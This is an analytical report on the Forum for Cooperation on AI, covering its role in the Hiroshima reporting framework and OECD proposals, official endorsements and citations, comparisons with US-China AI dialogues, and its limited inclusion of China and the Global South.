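FCAI has followed the Hiroshima process almost from the start. Participants heard a presentation on it on 17 October 2023, about two weeks before the G7 published the code of conduct, when little time was left to change the text. The OECD began a pilot of the reporting framework in July 2024 and finished developing it that year, according to Kerry and colleagues. FCAI held a dialogue on the framework on 27 May 2025. Brookings describes the framework as "upcoming" in its entry for the dialogue, but the main design work was over, so any advice from the dialogue could only have affected the questionnaire's first revision or how companies and governments used it.

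That revision came in May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. The updated framework draws on additional sources of data, and its backers are encouraging wider use of the OECD's existing scheme for classifying AI incidents. FCAI discussed the update on 23 July, after its release. The May 2025 dialogue was early enough to have contributed to the update, and participants raised questions there about the framework's future. The public entry does not list those questions, so readers cannot compare them with the changes.

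G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026 and adopted nine declarations. None of them mentioned the Hiroshima process, as Tanner and colleagues pointed out in the July briefing. This is awkward for the 2025 paper, which used the process as its main example of a successful network. A voluntary scheme needs political support, since companies have no legal duty to take part. Defenders of the network could reply that the OECD updated the framework anyway. The number of companies that file reports over the next year or two would be a better test than the wording of a summit text.

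FCAI still gives the framework a central place. In the guide to the April 2026 dialogue, Tanner and colleagues describe it as an "anchor" on which other instruments for managing risk can build, and as a "hook" when connected to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. Participants in the dialogue also used it as an example of an anchor, although they considered the OECD's AI Principles and its definition of AI closer to universal anchors. Some warned of "anchor inflation", in which so many documents count as anchors that the label no longer helps anyone decide what to build on.

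### The proposal to link the OECD's databases

The draft behind that discussion, *Decoding AI Governance*, came from outside FCAI. Partnership on AI published it jointly with Microsoft, a donor to both Brookings and CEPS. Partnership on AI planned a workshop on the draft, to be held before the AI summit in India, for its members, policymakers, and collaborators of Microsoft and Brookings. Some people at Brookings therefore probably knew the work before FCAI discussed it in April.

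On FCAI's side, Tanner and colleagues write that the mapping "follows recommendations" from FCAI's 2025 paper. The drafters may well have read the paper, and their aim of making many instruments work together without merging them is close to its argument. But Partnership on AI's introduction to the draft names a French statement on international AI governance and its accompanying map as the recent work it builds on.

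Participants at the April dialogue asked for maps that someone keeps up to date, a separate view for heavily regulated sectors such as health care and finance, and common terms for AI incidents that distinguish near misses from failures. They also wanted documents showing where frameworks overlap, so that a company complying with one would know how much of another it had already covered. One participant argued that technical systems need to be interoperable but laws need only be compatible, so that countries can keep their policy differences.

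The most concrete suggestion was to link the OECD's databases, and FCAI has an obvious way to pass it on to the OECD. Participants mentioned the expert group on risk and accountability in this connection. Tabassi belongs to that group, and Renda has co-chaired it.

But the idea may have come from the OECD. The work plan on the OECD group's page already included matching the main standards and frameworks to a common structure and building an interactive online tool to compare them. That page gives Renda the job title he held before November 2023, so the plan is probably more than two years older than the dialogue. It is unclear whether the OECD has since linked its databases. The summary of the July 2026 dialogue describes the changes to the Hiroshima framework but doesn't mention a link. If the OECD does link its databases, its earlier plan will explain the decision at least as well as the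 conversation at FCAI.

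## What officials and commentators say, and how similar dialogues compare

### A minister's praise

The clearest official remark about FCAI comes from Nadine Dorries, who had been the UK's Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport for just over a month. She gave the opening speech at the online symposium where FCAI launched its progress report on 27 October 2021. In the transcript, Brookings' *Aligning Technology Governance with Democratic Values* (2021), she says governments have to decide how to balance AI's benefits with its risks. She calls the report "excellent" and "another helpful step in that process", and adds that the discussions "we are having" through FCAI help too.

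Brookings later shortened the quotation and slightly changed its meaning. In its write-up of the launch, Brookings says Dorries called the report a helpful step towards international collaboration on AI, when she was talking about benefits and risks. It also left out the word "another". Five years later, the shorter version is still the only outside endorsement that Brookings quotes on its page about the forum.

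Guests at a launch usually praise the report, and Brookings told the audience that the UK government was one of its donors. Dorries's speech shows that the British government took part in FCAI and knew of the report, but not that the government meant to act on it. She mentioned none of the 15 recommendations and cited the report's content only once, on the importance of data, to support a commitment on data flows that the G7 had already made.

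### What regular participants said

The panel discussion at the launch is more informative, because Renda said that all five panellists had regularly attended FCAI's dialogues. This is the nearest thing to a public attendance list:

- Lynne Parker directed the White House's National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates AI work across federal agencies.
- Jon Whittle ran Data61, a part of Australia's national science agency.
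- Elissa Strome led Canada's AI strategy at CIFAR, the research organisation appointed to carry it out.
- Francesca Rossi led IBM's work on AI ethics.
- Rumman Chowdhury ran a team at Twitter that worked on the ethics and transparency of its algorithms.

In its first 18 months, then, FCAI had attracted people with real responsibility for national AI programmes.

Strome gave the most specific support, backing the final recommendation on large joint research projects, but warned against approaching them from a "Western-centric viewpoint". Parker welcomed more cooperation but did not credit FCAI with any of the American policies she described. She also noted that an existing executive order directed US agencies to cooperate with foreign regulators, particularly on emerging technologies. The US therefore already had, at least on paper, part of what FCAI proposed in its first recommendation.

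Whittle liked the report but thought it neglected three things. Governments and researchers needed to develop technical tools for responsible AI together, because each big company was building its own. Computer science courses needed more ethics. He was also nervous about singling out AI for regulation, since a company could escape the rules by arguing that its product was not really AI, and he would rather have talked about human values in software generally. This last point is an objection to FCAI's proposal for a common definition of AI. Renda promised to keep his points in mind, but no session in Brookings' public list of dialogues 15 to 29 is about education or skills.

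Rossi, who served with Renda on the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, recalled that its members had argued over the definition of AI and whether to have "redlines". FCAI's recommendations cover both subjects, so at least part of that debate is older than the forum.

### Independent citations

A short search (three web queries, two of a preprint archive and one of the news) found no official or scholarly document from outside FCAI's circle that cites one of its reports. Such citations may well exist, because the search did not cover legislative hearings or the seven governments' own documents, where a citation would matter most.

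The Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, lists the 2021 report by Kerry and colleagues in an online bibliography. The Living Library, an online collection, reprints the opening of that report's summary. An Australian policy library does much the same for the 2022 Brookings paper on joint research. These listings make the reports easier to find, but they don't show that anyone adopted a proposal or even used one as background.

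FCAI's hosts cite its work. The briefing for the April 2026 dialogue refers to the forum's 2025 paper, and the reading list that Tanner and colleagues compiled for the July dialogue includes an article by Kerry, who also co-wrote the briefing. Such citations are normal in a research programme, but they don't show how FCAI is regarded elsewhere.

Outsiders often discuss the forum's work without using its name. Broadband Breakfast's *American AI in a Changing World* (2025), a trade press report on a panel at FCAI's October 2025 conference, credits Brookings and never mentions FCAI. Dorries likewise described the 2021 report as "from Brookings". An official might do the same in a policy paper, and a search for FCAI would miss it. The OECD did not mention FCAI when it explained its new definition of AI, and that omission is better evidence than a search that finds nothing.

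### Officials at public events

*The American AI Stack and the World* (Brookings, 2025) lists no serving national government official among the speakers at the October 2025 conference on American AI exports. The only speaker from an intergovernmental body was Ursula Wynhoven of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Another speaker, Paul Timmers, had been a director at the European Commission, and Broadband Breakfast describes a third, Marc-Étienne Ouimette, as a member of Canada's National AI Task Force. The US government was partly shut down that month, which may explain why no American official spoke.

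Many more officials took part in a summit in Brussels on 11 December 2025. A conference company organised it and planned the programme with FCAI. According to Forum Europe's *Reflect on the International AI Summit 2025* (2025), the speakers included officials from three of the seven FCAI governments (the European Commission, Japan and Canada) and from Ireland, Brazil, India, the OECD and the World Trade Organization. FCAI's leaders moderated five of the six main sessions. In the last one, Wyckoff questioned Juha Heikkilä of the Commission, Karine Perset of the OECD and Akifumi Irie of Japan's communications ministry about international cooperation.

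The summit is good evidence that FCAI had access to officials. Its leaders could publicly question people who work on the subjects of its recommendations, and probably talked to them informally as well. But officials speak at many conferences, and the organiser's account mentions no decision or commitment that came out of this one.

### Comparison with two US-China dialogues

Brookings' track 2 talks with Tsinghua University on AI and national security are a useful comparison because Brookings also hosts FCAI, but with very different participants. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), published by CISS, the Tsinghua centre that takes part in the talks, reports 14 rounds since October 2019.

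Another set of talks brings Chinese officials and think tanks together with American organisations, including the Asia Society. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, mentions Chinese government departments but no American ones, so the talks may be track 1.5 only on the Chinese side.

| | FCAI | Brookings-Tsinghua | China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue |
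|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Track 1.5 | Track 2 | Track 1.5, according to Global Times |
| First met | 2020 | 2019 | 2023 |
| Who attends | Officials of seven governments; people from companies, universities and civil society | American and Chinese experts, some of them former officials | Chinese officials and think tanks; American organisations |
| China takes part | No | Yes | Yes |
| Subject | AI regulation, standards and research | AI and national security | Political trust, trade, AI and science |
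| Output | Reports, recommendations and meeting summaries | A glossary and some shared positions | Proposals, according to Chinese state media |
| Documented effect on a government decision | None found | None proven, though two presidents later endorsed a shared position | None found |

The shared position in the Brookings-Tsinghua column is that humans, not AI systems, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported in April 2024 that both teams held this view. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in Lima that November. At an event two months later, a speaker for the hosts was "proud to say" that the presidents had done so, according to Brookings' transcript (2025).

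The timing fits and the match is close, but only the hosts connect the two, and both governments could have reached such a basic principle without the hosts' help. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that the presidents' statement was not a formal agreement.

This is still a better case for influence than any FCAI has. The experts published a specific position, which the two leaders later adopted. FCAI's nearest equivalent is the definition of AI, but there the forum was endorsing work the OECD had already done. The subject may explain some of the difference. Two presidents can agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons, whereas an AI law has hundreds of provisions and many contributors, which makes any one dialogue's contribution hard to identify.

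R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Tsinghua talks, makes a modest case for track 2 in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He says that officials don't have time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, and that governments can disown what outsiders come up with. FCAI's serving officials can influence decisions more directly, but they probably speak more carefully than former officials would.

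The Tsinghua talks also show that unofficial dialogue can be far from producing an official result. Brookings wrote that the teams were discreet partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to talk directly. Biden and Xi endorsed an official AI dialogue in November 2023. Ryan Hass of Brookings, who takes part in the Tsinghua talks, calls the Biden administration's one attempt at it "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations.

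Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a new official dialogue in May 2026. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that their summit in Washington that September ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for a hotline on AI incidents. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) reports that the official dialogue and an emergency channel were moving forward by November. The Tsinghua talks may have helped, but both governments had also become more worried about AI-assisted attacks on computer networks and critical infrastructure.

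### A group without China or the Global South

FCAI's seven governments do not include China, India or any country in Africa or Latin America. The practical argument for such a small group is that governments with similar aims can go straight to the details. Officials are also more likely to admit a draft law's weak points to partners than to rivals. Kerry gave a political reason at the 2021 launch, saying that China was trying to "go it alone" on AI and that democracies needed a coherent alternative.

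The UN held its Global Dialogue in July 2026. Some participants at FCAI's dialogue later that month found the UN discussion too abstract, which gives some support to the practical argument. The UN has so far authorised only one more meeting.

But the UN's consultations also support the objection to FCAI's membership. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to build their own skills and infrastructure. Most other groups put safety first. FCAI's 2021 recommendations mainly covered regulation, standards and research, and included little on helping poorer countries take part. A forum with more of those countries would probably have chosen different priorities. More than one participant in FCAI's July dialogue called the UN meeting the first genuine chance for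 governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, which suggests that smaller groups had not included them well enough.

FCAI replies that it discusses these countries' concerns and invites their experts to its public events. Participants raised the inclusion of the Global South as a common concern in March 2023, and that June they discussed Brazil's draft AI bill. According to Brookings, the February 2024 dialogue covered the strategies of the African Union and six African countries, including Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. Participants also considered how to involve the Global South in their own policymaking. A year later they discussed Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico. The October 2025 conference included a panel of speakers from AI organisations in Asia, Latin America and Africa.

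This reply is only partly convincing. It is unclear whether any African or Latin American official attended the sessions on their regions, and none of their governments has become a member. The speakers at the October conference also wanted things FCAI cannot give them. According to Brookings, Lyantoniette Chua of AI Safety Asia called for multilateral funds and platforms that would let middle powers help set norms. John Kamara, who founded an AI centre in Africa, wanted job creation and local ownership of data.

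FCAI has never argued for complete separation from China. Its 2021 report encouraged Chinese participation in technical standards work, and at the launch Meltzer warned against turning standards bodies into another arena for geopolitical rivalry. At the Brussels summit, Kerry interviewed Lan Xue, a dean at Tsinghua, about China's role in AI. Brookings already talks to Chinese experts about security, so it is reasonable for FCAI to concentrate on regulation among partners.

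However, those partners are less like-minded than they were in 2021. At the October 2025 conference, Timmers warned that American talk of values and dominance could strain transatlantic cooperation. In July 2026, FCAI participants discussed Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains that the EU had just joined. Many of its members wanted assurances that they would keep access to the most advanced American models. Such disagreements make private talks among the seven more useful, but they weaken the claim that the group can move quickly because its members agree.

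Some problems also have to be discussed with China. At the July dialogue, participants doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the US and China cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond to incidents involving AI models that anyone can download. FCAI can help its seven governments prepare a position on such incidents, but China isn't a member, so they can't find out there whether it would accept that position.
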